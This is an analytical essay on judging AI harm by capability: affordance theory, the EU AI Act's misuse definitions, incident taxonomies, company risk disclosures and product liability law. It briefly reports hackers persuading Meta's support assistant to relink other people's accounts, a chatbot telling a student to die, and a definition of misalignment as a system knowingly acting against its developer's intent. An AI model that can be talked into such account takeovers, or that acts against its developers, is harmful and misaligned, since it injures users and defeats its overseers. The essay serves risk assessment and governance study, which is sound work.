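# Foreseeable Misuse and Core Affordances: Judging Harm at the Level of a Capability

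## What edge case, foreseeable misuse and core affordance mean

In product safety, foreseeable misuse is use of a product outside its maker's stated purpose that anyone who knows how people behave could predict. Risk assessors use this term and the looser "edge case" to separate a technology's harmful uses from the uses it was made for. These labels fit many products, but they fit badly when a harmful use needs only what the technology already does well.

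A screwdriver turns screws, but occasionally someone stabs a person with one. A lock pick opens a lock without its key, whether the user is a locksmith helping a locked-out customer or a burglar. An undressing app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude of that person and does nothing else. Few people would blame the screwdriver's maker for the stabbing or call undressing people a misuse of the app. The lock pick is harder to judge because the burglar does exactly what the locksmith does with it. It is a clear case of dual use, which means that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

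Many AI capabilities resemble the lock pick. A capability is something a model or system can reliably do, such as editing a photograph of a real person or finding flaws in software. A core affordance is a use that draws directly on what the capability does well, needs no significant modification, and is hard to remove without losing uses that people value. Burglary looks like a core affordance of the lock pick. Whether the term is precise depends on the older idea of an affordance.

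### Affordance as a matter of degree

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the term "affordance" and gave his best-known account of it in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). In an interview with Laddapong (2021), *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, the sociologist Jenny Davis traced Gibson's idea to work on how Second World War pilots dealt with their aircraft. For Gibson, an affordance is a relation between an animal and its surroundings. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, so a ledge that an adult can sit on may be too high for a child.

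Donald Norman brought the concept of affordances into design with *The Design of Everyday Things*. He described the designer as a kind of psychologist, whose job is to use an object's form to show people how they ought to use it. A designed object therefore has a right use and can be misused, unlike Gibson's ledge, which had no designer.

Both accounts invite the yes-or-no question of whether a thing affords an action. Davis and Chouinard (2016), in *Theorizing Affordances*, called this a false binary, and Davis's book *How Artifacts Afford* (2020) replaces it with six verbs. A technology can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow. Kozlowska's (2021) summary of the book, also titled *How Artifacts Afford*, explains how they differ. Requests and demands are pressures that begin with the technology, and only a request leaves the user a choice. Encouraging, discouraging and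 refusing describe how the design responds to something the user is already trying to do. Allowing is neutral. The verbs are metaphors for design features. For example, a web form requests a phone number if the box for it is optional, and demands one if the form can't be submitted without it.

Davis adds three conditions that determine which users a given verb applies to: perception (what the user knows about the object's functions), dexterity (the user's skill in operating it), and cultural and institutional legitimacy (how far the user's surroundings support the use). For a lock pick, the verb is "refuse" when the user is a novice who lacks the dexterity, and "allow" when the user is trained. Legitimacy also varies by user, since a locksmith can carry picks without comment, while a stranger in a stairwell at night may have to explain them.

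The scale distinguishes between products that all make the same use possible. Photo-editing software allowed people to forge nude photographs long before undressing apps existed, but only the few with the skill and hours to spend. An app with one upload button encourages the forgery and requires no dexterity. Davis doesn't provide a way to measure these differences, however, so two analysts may disagree about whether the same product allows a use or encourages it.

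### Intended purpose, misuse and the three senses of "edge case"

Article 3(12) of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from this purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from the system's interaction with other systems.

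*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces the idea of intended purpose to European product safety and consumer law. A manufacturer of geotextiles, the permeable fabrics that reinforce or drain ground, must follow one European standard for fabric meant for roads and another for fabric meant for dams. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that stood two centimetres taller than advertised, because the buyer wanted it for competitions with a height limit. In both examples, the purpose can be written down, and the product is legally required to suit it.

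Misuse is judged against the purpose stated in the provider's documents, so a provider can change what counts as misuse by rewriting the documents, without changing the system. An undressing app, a kind of system the EU has since banned, falls outside Article 3(13) because its harmful use is its stated purpose and so does not depart from that purpose.

General-purpose models raise the opposite difficulty. Boine and Rolnick point out that GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, had no intended purpose, and they compare later efforts to fit such models into the Act to forcing a square peg into a round hole. A use can't depart from a purpose that the provider never stated. If the provider instead states the purpose as any lawful use, every unlawful use is misuse by definition, including uses that the model supports as readily as any other.

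Under the Act, a provider of a high-risk system has to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the risks of using the system for its intended purpose. For example, a doctor under time pressure who accepts a diagnostic system's suggestions without reading them may be misusing it, but the provider still has to plan for this.

"Edge case" carries no such duty, and the Act does not define it. Engineers use the phrase for an input or condition at the limits of what a system handles, which makes it a claim about frequency. In talk about products, it can also mean a use that the product is not for, which is a claim about intent, or a matter that can wait, which is a claim about importance. One of these claims can be true when the others are false. People often stand on dining chairs to change light bulbs, and some fall badly, so the use is common and important even though chair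 makers do not intend it. A parachute failure is rare and unintended, but it is very important. An assessor who has shown only that nobody intended a use has not shown that it is rare or that it can wait.

### Four tests

It helps to ask the questions separately. The four tests below are working distinctions for comparing evidence and do not come from a statute or standard.

- The purpose test asks whether the maker designed, marketed or priced the product for the harmful use.
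- The use-share test asks what share of actual use is harmful, and of which total.
- The ease test asks whether ordinary users get the harmful result reliably and without significant modification.
- The separability test asks whether the maker can remove or block the harmful use while the valued uses survive.

The three products give different patterns of answers.

| Harmful use | Purpose | Use share | Ease | Separability |
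|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabbing with a screwdriver | No | Tiny, out of all uses | Yes | Not separable |
| Burglary with a lock pick | No, unless the seller courts burglars | Depends on the total | Only after practice | Not separable |
| Faking nudes with an undressing app | Yes | Nearly all | Yes | No other use to save |

The tests disagree about the screwdriver. Purpose and use share suggest that stabbing is an edge case. Ease and separability suggest that it is a core affordance, because an attacker needs little skill and no modification, and a maker who softened the shaft or rounded the tip would have a tool that no longer drives screws. But those two tests alone would make stabbing a core affordance of every stiff, pointed household object. Stabbing does not meet the remaining element of the definition, because it makes no use of what the screwdriver is good at, which is transmitting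 a twist to the head of a screw. The screwdriver also gives an attacker little that a kitchen knife does not, so its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, is close to zero.

Burglary draws directly on what a lock pick does well. A locksmith's job differs from a burglar's only in the consent of the person behind the door, and a pick cannot be designed to work only with consent, so separability fails completely. The result of the use-share test depends on what one counts. A hobbyist who opens the same practice lock a hundred times a month adds a hundred harmless openings, while a working burglar adds a few harmful ones, so the harmful share of all openings may be almost nothing. The share of lock pick owners who use them for harm could be a good deal higher, and the share of burglaries that involve picking is a different measure again. The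 result of the ease test depends on the user, and a cheap electric pick that anyone could operate would change it even if sellers' intentions stayed the same.

For the undressing app, the purpose test is enough. The separability test barely applies because the app has only one function. But such an app may run on a general image model that also retouches portraits or shows customers how a coat would look on them. For the model, separability does matter, and the purpose test may give the opposite result, because the model's maker may never have marketed it for nudes. The same picture can therefore count as intended use of the app and misuse of the model. An assessor has to state whether they are assessing the app or the model before applying any of the tests.

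### The argument that technology is neutral

One familiar view is that technology is neutral and only the people who use it do harm, which would make judging harm at the level of a capability seem misguided. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended this view in his 2014 essay "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". As Heyndels (2023) reconstructs the argument in *Technology and Neutrality*, an artefact can embody a moral value only if someone can identify that value in it empirically, and nobody can, so no artefact embodies moral values. Pitt looks at a bridge, finds bricks, stones and pavement, and asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. He also defines a value as an endorsement by a person or group that motivates action, which a bridge could hardly contain. Heyndels objects that a value is the thing people endorse, such as fairness or loyalty, rather than the act of endorsing it.

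The standard counterexample to Pitt's view that artefacts *cannot* embody values is the low bridges that the planner Robert Moses ordered on Long Island. Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that they reflected Moses's racial prejudice and made some places harder to reach by public transport. Later writers have disputed the history. Heyndels replies that the dispute does not save Pitt's view, since a merely possible case is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. This reply is logically sound but offers little to a reader who wants to know about actual bridges.

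A better argument, from Heyndels, is that artefacts are more than physical objects. Unlike a lump of steel, a hammer can be a bad example of its kind, because it has a function it can fail to perform well. Ordinary research can investigate functions. Historians use letters and records to establish what a designer wanted, and anthropologists work out what an object does for a community whose members may never have thought about it.

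Heyndels also distinguishes several functions that the word "purpose" covers. The originally intended function is the one the designer had in mind. An intended-use function comes from later users. For example, people have deliberately killed with dynamite, though most accounts deny that Alfred Nobel meant them to, and Heyndels thinks the killing may help explain why dynamite still exists. A non-intended function is one that nobody sought, as with the HP camera that in 2009 tracked a white woman's face but failed to track a Black man's. The purpose test concerns the first function and the use-share test concerns the second. Heyndels suggests that an artefact comes to embody a different value when most of its later uses differ morally from the original intention. That criterion does not address a use that is uncommon but very harmful, and dynamite may be such a case if it is used mostly for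 mining and construction.

The philosopher Michael Klenk argues against using designers' intentions to decide what values an object embodies, and Heyndels tries to answer his criticism of an earlier account that did so. Klenk objects that nobody can identify those intentions by examining the finished object, and that two physically identical objects would embody different values if their makers had wanted different things. He looks instead at what an object enables, for whom and under which conditions, which is close to the ease test. An assault rifle makes killing easy for almost anyone who tries, and for Klenk that is enough to make it morally bad, whatever its designer intended.

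Pitt is right that responsibility belongs to people, and Heyndels agrees. But a risk assessor does not need to settle the rest of the dispute. The neutrality thesis is a claim about where moral value resides, and even if it is true, it gives no reason to leave a use out of the assessment. For example, a shop deciding whom to sell a lock pick to needs to know which locks it could open and who would use it, whether or not the pick contains values.

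### Intended harm and foreseen harm

A maker can accept all of this and still appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. The doctrine holds that an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect that it would be wrong to cause on purpose. It usually has four conditions: the act is permissible in itself, the agent aims only at the good effect, the harm is not the means to that effect, and the good effect is important enough to justify the harm. A doctor who prescribes a useful drug with known, tolerable side effects meets all four.

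"Unintended" is easily confused with "unforeseen". According to the encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences*, the military calls injury to people and property other than the intended target "collateral damage". The entry's example is the destruction of the Chinese embassy during NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, which NATO described as a mistake. But the term also covers the deaths of civilians who live beside a military target, which planners can foresee.

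Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, find the same shift in talk about technology. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences, and attributed people's failure to anticipate them to ignorance, error and a preoccupation with immediate results. Citing the policy analyst Frank de Zwart, Parvin and Pollock note that later writers replaced the word with "unintended". This change hides the category of consequences that somebody expected and accepted but did not want.

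Parvin and Pollock illustrate this with a conversation in a coffee shop, a composite of several they have had. An enthusiast for smart cities praises a central traffic system that clears the road for ambulances. A colleague raises mass surveillance, the danger of a hack that spreads across the whole city, and the long wait the patient will still face at the hospital. The enthusiast replies, "Sure. There are always unintended consequences." This ends the discussion, even though the colleague has just foreseen each of these problems. Parvin and Pollock argue that calling such harms unintended consequences marks them as "too difficult, too out of scope, too out of reach, or too messy" and leaves them to ethics boards or policy makers. In a related move they call the "angel trick", a specialist claims authority over a narrow domain and professes to be powerless everywhere else. They add that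 designers seem more willing to claim the unplanned benefits.

"Edge case" can serve as the same excuse when it means "out of scope". Parvin and Pollock rely on a composite anecdote and what they call a quick survey of usage, which show that the excuse exists but not how often either phrase is used to make it. In legal scholarship, *From Invisible Hands to Perversity* (Faust, 2025) continues the criticism by treating "unintended consequences" as neoliberal rhetoric.

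A defender of double effect can welcome most of this. Parvin and Pollock object to confusing intending an outcome with anticipating it, and the doctrine depends on that distinction. A shop that sells lock picks knowing that a few buyers will be burglars is surely less to blame than one that supplies burglars for a share of what they steal.

The doctrine does require more of a maker than not intending the harm, though. Its last condition requires weighing the harm against the good, which a maker can't do if the risk assessment left the harm out. Another condition is that the harm must not be the means to the good. An undressing app fails this condition outright, and it is harder for any product to meet when the harmful use brings in paying customers, because some of the maker's revenue then comes through the harm.

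The doctrine of double effect also doesn't fit most cases of misuse exactly, because it concerns what an agent's own act brings about, and in misuse another person's free choice comes between the maker's act and the harm. That choice probably reduces the maker's blame, but by less the easier it was to predict. It doesn't change the size of the harm, which a risk assessor needs to know whatever the maker intended.

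### The objection that everything affords everything

An ingenious person can use nearly any object for nearly any purpose. A critic may therefore conclude that "core affordance" is an empty term that an assessor can attach to whatever harm is in the news.

Klenk considers a version of this worry using a comic short film about a murderer who takes years to kill someone with a spoon. Klenk concedes that spoons afford killing, but only to a vanishingly small degree. Three questions distinguish a spoon from a rifle: how many people gain the ability to kill with it, how likely they are to succeed if they try in normal circumstances, and how normal those circumstances are. Davis's verbs give much the same result, since a spoon does not encourage murder.

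The definition of a core affordance is stricter than either scale, because a use has to meet all of its conditions. The spoon example fails nearly all of them. Stabbing with a screwdriver fails one, since it makes no use of what the tool is good at. Burglary with a lock pick, by someone trained to use it, meets them all. Anyone who calls a harmful use a core affordance of a model is also predicting that users will get the harmful result without significant modification, and that attempts to remove the harmful use will damage uses people value. If developers remove it and the valued uses survive, it was not a core affordance.

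The words "significant", "valued" and "well" still require some judgement. Klenk doubts that anyone can define normal circumstances without appeal to practical interests, and the same probably goes for these words. The description of the capability matters most. If a screwdriver is described as a rigid steel rod with a hard tip, stabbing draws on exactly what it does well. An assessor who chooses the description after seeing the harm can make almost any use look core or marginal. Assessors can guard against this by settling the description before they look at the harmful use, and by basing it on the uses people value, such as turning screws for a screwdriver or opening locks for a lock pick.

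## How risk documents and incident records label harmful uses

Risk reports and AI incident records sort harms into categories, which usually separate harm that a person causes on purpose from harm that a faulty system causes. Different documents may classify a harmful use of a system that works correctly in different ways, and some may have no category for it.

### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

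The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its glossary defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally. A malfunction is a system's failure to operate "as intended by its developer or user". Systemic risks arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations or society, rather than directly from what the AI can do.

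When a system does what its maker built it to do and harms someone because its user wanted it to, the harm counts as malicious use, not malfunction. Bengio and colleagues discuss undressing ("nudify") apps in the same section as frauds that criminals commit with general-purpose tools. The malicious use category depends only on the user's intention, so it does not separate makers who built a product for the harm from makers who tried to prevent it.

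Some cases fit the three categories badly. If the safety filter of an ordinary image editor fails and a student makes a fake nude of a classmate, the event is malicious use, but arguably also a malfunction, because the developer didn't intend the editor to produce such images. Companion apps, which offer users a chatbot as a friend or partner, are hard to classify for a different reason. When developers optimise these apps to hold users' attention, some users become dependent on them, even though the apps work as planned and nobody intends harm. Bengio and colleagues cover this dependence in their chapter on malicious use, while noting that it is unintentional, and return to companion apps under systemic risks.

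Google DeepMind defines misuse partly by the developer's intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes four areas of risk. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against that intent. Mistakes are harms that the system causes unknowingly and the developer did not intend. Structural risks come from interactions in which no single person or system is at fault.

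An undressing app falls outside all four areas. Its user does what the developer wants, the software makes no mistake, and one person could have prevented the harm by not uploading the photograph. Shah and colleagues call the areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and chose them to group harms that need similar countermeasures. That omission is reasonable for a laboratory planning its own defences, since it need not defend against harm it intends, but a regulator or outside assessor can't assume that the developer means well.

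At the other extreme, the *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) has a misuse category for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes". It includes deepfakes, attacks that make a model ignore its instructions, and employees' use of AI tools their company has not approved. Readers could learn little from a misuse total under this definition about how many people meant harm or whether they needed to modify anything.

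### Usage policies, capability thresholds and warnings to investors

Developers address harmful uses in two main kinds of document. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a product. A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for in its most advanced models, and what the developer will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

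Shah and colleagues write that Google DeepMind's staff first work out plausible ways someone could cause severe harm with a model, such as by attacking critical infrastructure. They then write tasks that require the relevant skills and set a capability threshold tied to a score on those tasks. If a model scores below the threshold, they can argue that misuse is implausible and that the model needs no special safeguards. If it scores above, they can train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, limit access to vetted users, and guard it against theft. Testers then try to defeat the safeguards.

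Google DeepMind's paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" defines misuse by the user's intention but tests for it by the model's capability. A model that can do a dangerous task needs safeguards even if the usage policy already forbids the task. But the paper covers only harms "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A fake nude or a scam with a cloned voice is far below that level, so such harms are left to usage policies and ordinary product safeguards.

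Usage policies also leave gaps. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, noted that policies generally forbid making sexual images of children or of non-consenting adults, whatever the user does with the images afterwards. They also found troubling uses that did not necessarily break any policy. In February 2024, for example, two activist groups generated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press the US Congress to act on gun violence. When a policy doesn't mention a use, readers can't tell whether the developer failed to predict it or decided to accept it.

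Companies that sell shares to the American public must also warn investors about material risks, those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) quotes several differently worded warnings. In January 2024, Alphabet warned of "Unintended consequences, uses, or customization of our AI tools and systems". In October 2023, Snap, the maker of Snapchat, warned of the consequences if its AI products "fail to perform as intended" or produce harmful or misleading outputs. Microsoft's 2018 annual report referred to "AI solutions that are controversial because of their impact on human rights".

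Alphabet's phrase covers uses that the company did not plan, and Snap's covers products that go wrong. Only Microsoft's clearly covers products that customers use exactly as Microsoft sold them. None of the three contains the word "foreseeable", but a company that warns investors about an unintended use has, at least in general terms, foreseen it. Alphabet does use the idea in its AI principles, which committed it to proceed only where the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks.

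### One incident, two labels

Allmendinger and colleagues also built the largest incident collection discussed here, with 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. The incidents came from three public databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository, and a monitor that the OECD compiles from news reports. A large language model then labelled every incident using a written codebook.

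The codebook separates two questions that people usually merge under the word "misuse". One is what kind of harm is involved, which the coder answers by picking one of 24 risk types from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from published frameworks. These types belong to seven domains, including "Malicious Actors & Misuse", which covers any case where someone deliberately used AI to cause harm.

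Coders also decide whether the harmful use was within the system's intended purpose, following the AI Act's definitions. They record what the provider presents the system as being for, then label the use as within that purpose, misuse, or unclear. Misuse includes cases where a system "worked as designed but was turned to harm". Under the codebook, coders do not judge whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is a legal question.

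The same event can therefore count as misuse under one label and intended use under the other. The table applies the definitions to the case of a student who makes a fake nude of a classmate.

| Classification | With an undressing app | With a general image editor |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malicious use, arguably also a malfunction |
| Shah and colleagues | Outside all four areas | Misuse |
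| Allmendinger and colleagues, risk type | Malicious actors and misuse | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, purpose | Within purpose | Misuse |

The repository has a risk type for AI with dangerous capabilities, which seems designed for hazards of this kind, but incident coders will seldom use it. The codebook's first rule for ambiguous cases is to ask who drove the harm, and if a person did so deliberately, coders assign the incident to the misuse domain. A capability that many people exploit will therefore appear in the records as a series of separate misuses.

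The label given to an April 2026 attack on Meta depended on such rules. Hackers persuaded the company's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, which let them take over the accounts. Allmendinger and colleagues class this as a security vulnerability because attacks on AI systems have their own risk type. The attack also resembles burglary with a lock pick, since the assistant's job was to get people back into locked accounts. But a better identity check would presumably stop the hackers and still let the owners in. By the separability test, this was a flaw Meta could fix rather than a core affordance.

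The purpose label could show how much recorded harm comes from intended use, but Allmendinger and colleagues base their analysis on risk type, so their main figures do not give this split. Someone could count it using the purpose field in their released dataset, but the count would need checking by hand. Two language models agreed closely on risk type, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 to 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The paper gives similar figures for its other main labels, but not for purpose.

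Human coders also find it difficult to distinguish improper use from malicious use. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two researchers independently labelled incidents from a set of 1,331 that involved children, and this distinction was among those they agreed on least.

### Why misuse drops out of company filings

Allmendinger and colleagues studied whether companies had warned investors about a type of harm before it happened. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and found 1,901 incidents in which a company involved had filed reports before and after the incident. In half of these, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing.

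The malicious-use domain makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 matched ones. Of its 3,828 incidents, 1,706 have no named organisation that provided or deployed the system. Many others involve private companies, public bodies or individuals, none of which file reports with the US securities regulator. A news story about a cloned voice may describe the victim and the loss without identifying the software. Allmendinger and colleagues also counted the suppliers of underlying components, such as a general-purpose model inside another company's app, but this added only 53 incidents across all domains. The missing names make it hard for an assessor to trace harm back to a capability.

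Companies never disclosed the risk type involved in 42% of the matched incidents of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, compared with 50% of all matched incidents. The undisclosed share was lower for system failures, such as crashes and false outputs, at 33%. It was far higher for disinformation and surveillance, which the repository also classes as malicious use, at 62 of 64 incidents.

The misuse label alone therefore does not explain which harms companies leave out of their disclosures. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when someone can make them pay for it. Scam victims usually bear their own losses, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what third parties post. Disinformation harms the public at large, so hardly anyone has a claim. The study's disclosure data fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the study did not measure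 costs.

Companies' warnings also seem to follow general alarm about AI more than their own experience. By the end of 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, only one company in the sample had disclosed AI-enabled cyberattacks or weapons as a risk. By the third quarter of 2026, 45% had. Only 6% of companies' first disclosures of a risk type came within 12 months after the company suffered an incident of that type. Broader surveys found the same surge. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of over 30,000 annual reports, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that the share of S&P 500 companies calling AI a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72%.

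In this study, an incident can count as disclosed even if the company's filing mentioned the risk only in general terms. For example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, and the incident counts as disclosed because Alphabet had already listed "harmful content" among the risks of AI. Two language models checked a sample of 94 matches between incidents and filings and judged that the filing described the right kind of harm in 89, but almost half of those 89 relied on general sentences like Alphabet's.

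When a filing doesn't mention a harm, the omission is just as hard to interpret. Companies write these filings for investors, so a company may have studied a harm to outsiders carefully and still left it out because it would not affect the share price. The study also excludes private companies, although it links OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

### What developers write in model cards

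Model cards come closer to describing the capability. A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses and limits. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 460,000 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It compared the risks on the cards with 967 risks from the MIT repository, which represented researchers' concerns, and with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database.

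Malicious use accounted for 22% of the recorded harms, 17% of the researchers' risks and only 4% of the developers' risks. Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot and think misuse is hard to anticipate because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. That explanation is weak for many of the harms they cite. Someone who makes a deepfake to impersonate a politician is using a video model for what it does well, so its developer hardly needs to predict anything unusual.

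The gap may also have more ordinary causes. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections contained only the template's request for details. Of all the risk sections, 96% were exact copies of others. The comparison counts a risk each time it appears, so widely copied text has a large effect on the results. The models also differ from those in the news. About 62% were language models, whose developers have little reason to warn about fake videos.

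The card for one text-to-video model listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk. Rao and colleagues criticise this entry as too vague to help anyone reduce the harm, and it does omit the victim and the situation. But it is one of the few entries that treat the capability itself as the hazard. Most users presumably want realistic faces from such a model, and fraudsters need them too. A useful entry would add who could misuse the faces, against whom, and how easily.

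Rao and colleagues also faced the classification problem in their study when they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort risks into categories and checked the results against the repository's human labels. One risk concerned an ideal system that someone uses "for a purpose unintended by its creators". GPT-4o classified it under malicious use, while the human coders had classified it under failures and limitations of AI systems. The researchers accept that both labels are defensible.

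### Misuse with ordinary features

None of these labels records how much effort a misuse takes. Marchal and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, examined this directly in 191 cases of misuse that news outlets, blogs and social media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. For each case, they asked whether people had used what the system could already do or had attacked the system itself, for example by disabling its safeguards or corrupting its training data.

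In nearly nine cases out of ten, people used existing capabilities, and most needed little technical expertise. Impersonation was the most common tactic, usually with tools that generate speech or video. In one fraud, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with AI-generated versions of colleagues. People who altered photographs of others often used the same features that let any user remove an object from a picture or extend its background. All but two of the attacks on AI systems were research demonstrations, and one of the two exceptions was an attempt to stop AI developers from using artists' work without permission.

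By the ease test, then, the harmful result in the reported cases mostly needed no significant modification, a fact that the label "edge case" would hide. How far this extends is unclear. A journalist may not know that a fraudster had to get around a filter first, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may occur without publicity. The cases are also old for this technology. Companies have since added safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers now use general-purpose AI in cyber operations.

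The 191 cases can't show what share of all use is harmful, because the researchers selected only misuse. Incident databases have the same limitation because they don't record harmless uses. They also rely heavily on news coverage, which favours large, English-speaking companies and striking stories. Their figures vary with their sources. Malicious use accounts for 22% of harms in the data used by Rao and colleagues and 43% in the larger, later collection by Allmendinger and colleagues, but the difference could reflect the addition of a news-based monitor as much as a rise in misuse.

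*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI, compares an index of incidents with an index of usage and finds that usage is growing substantially faster. The incident index, however, adds together harms that occurred, misuse that companies blocked, and allegations in lawsuits. A company that detects and bans more fraudsters would push the index up even if fewer people lost money. The usage index combines numbers of users, the volume of text that models process, and customers' spending. Dividing one index by the other would therefore not give the harmful share of users, text, or spending. To measure the harmful share of a single capability's uses, an assessor needs a sample of those uses, including ones that journalists would not report.

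## How product liability courts treat foreseeable misuse

When an injured person sues the maker of a product, the maker often argues that somebody misused it. A risk assessor can classify the harm as misuse and stop there, but a judge has to decide whether the maker should pay. Product liability law therefore has a long record of arguments about when misuse excuses the maker.

Each U.S. state has its own product liability rules. Many judges borrow from the Restatements, which are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement is not binding until a court or legislature adopts it.

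### Defects and the risk-utility test

To hold a manufacturer liable for an injury, the plaintiff usually has to show that the product was defective. *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter in a CALI casebook, describes the three kinds of defect that courts widely recognise. In a manufacturing defect, one unit departs from its design, like a ladder with a cracked rung. In a design defect, every unit matches the design, but the design is unreasonably dangerous. In a failure to warn, the product comes without adequate warnings or instructions. Misuse cases usually concern design or warnings, because the product worked as designed.

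Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the danger of the design against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted the consumer expectations test in favour of the risk-utility test.

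Suppose that one power saw in 10,000 injures somebody, at an average cost of $100,000, so injuries cost $10 per saw sold. A guard that prevents 90% of these injuries saves $9 per saw, so if the guard costs $6, a saw without it is defective. Now suppose that half the injuries happen to people cutting wood in a way the manual forbids. If the court ignores those injuries, the guard saves only $4.50 per saw, which is less than it costs, and a saw without it is not defective.

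Real courts seldom have such figures. Many use seven factors that the law professor John Wade published in 1973. One factor, which is close to the separability test, is whether the maker could remove the danger without making the product less useful or too expensive.

### How foreseeable misuse entered the law

Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, made sellers liable for unreasonably dangerous defects even if they had taken all possible care. Comment h limited the rule to products that were unsafe in normal handling and consumption. A seller was not liable if a customer knocked a bottle against a radiator to get the cap off, or if a child ate too much candy and fell ill. But a seller who had reason to expect danger from a particular use might have to warn about it, as with a drug that is safe only in limited doses.

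Courts in the 1960s disagreed about how far a product's purpose limited its maker's duty. In 1966 a federal appeals court held that General Motors did not have to design a car frame to protect people in a collision. The court reasoned that collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose, even though General Motors could foresee them. Two years later another federal appeals court took the opposite view, which eventually prevailed. It held that crashes are a predictable result of normal driving, so General Motors had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause.

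Under section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement (Third) on product liability, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and omitting that design makes the product not reasonably safe. Section 2(c) applies the same reasoning to warnings. Comment m limits both rules to uses that a seller can reasonably be expected to foresee, so a seller need not guard against every conceivable misuse.

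Under comment p, misuse can affect the decision on whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the injury, or how the jury divides the blame, which is called comparative responsibility. A forbidden cut with the saw affects the question of defect, because the missing guard would have protected that user too. If the user had already taken off one guard, the lack of a better one may not have caused the injury. If a jury puts 40% of the blame on the user, many states reduce the damages by 40%.

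Proof of misuse alone therefore ends the case only if the misuse was so unreasonable, unusual and costly to avoid that the maker had no duty to guard against it. The comment gives the example of a student who climbs onto the top bar of a chair's back to reach a shelf. Standing on the seat presumably wouldn't meet that test, because people often do it.

Some states address misuse by statute. In Michigan, a manufacturer is liable for harm from misuse only if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and the judge rather than the jury decides whether it was.

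### How precisely a maker must foresee the misuse

One evening in 1969, a teenager in Maryland poured Fabergé's Tigress cologne on a lit candle to scent it. The cologne flared up and burned her friend Nancy Moran. The bottle had no warning about fire. A jury found for Moran, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, and the state's intermediate appeal court agreed with him. Powers (1974), in *Moran v. Williams*, framed the question for that court as whether Fabergé should have foreseen that two teenage girls would try to scent a burning candle with its cologne, which hardly anyone could have foreseen.

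In *Moran v. Fabergé, Inc.* (1975), Maryland's highest court restored the verdict. It asked whether the company could reasonably foresee that the cologne might come near a flame in a home, where people normally use it. Fabergé knew the cologne would ignite, and it did not need to foresee exactly how the cologne and flame would meet. The court added that a warning costs only a little more printing on the label, so the balance nearly always favours giving one. O'Donnell accepted the general principles but dissented, emphasising that a supplier's liability is for use in the manner for which it supplied the product.

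The two appeal courts disagreed mainly about how to describe the event. Powers described one user's odd behaviour, while the higher court described a property of the liquid and the places where people keep it. The higher court's approach is better suited to judging a capability, but it has no obvious limit, since almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough.

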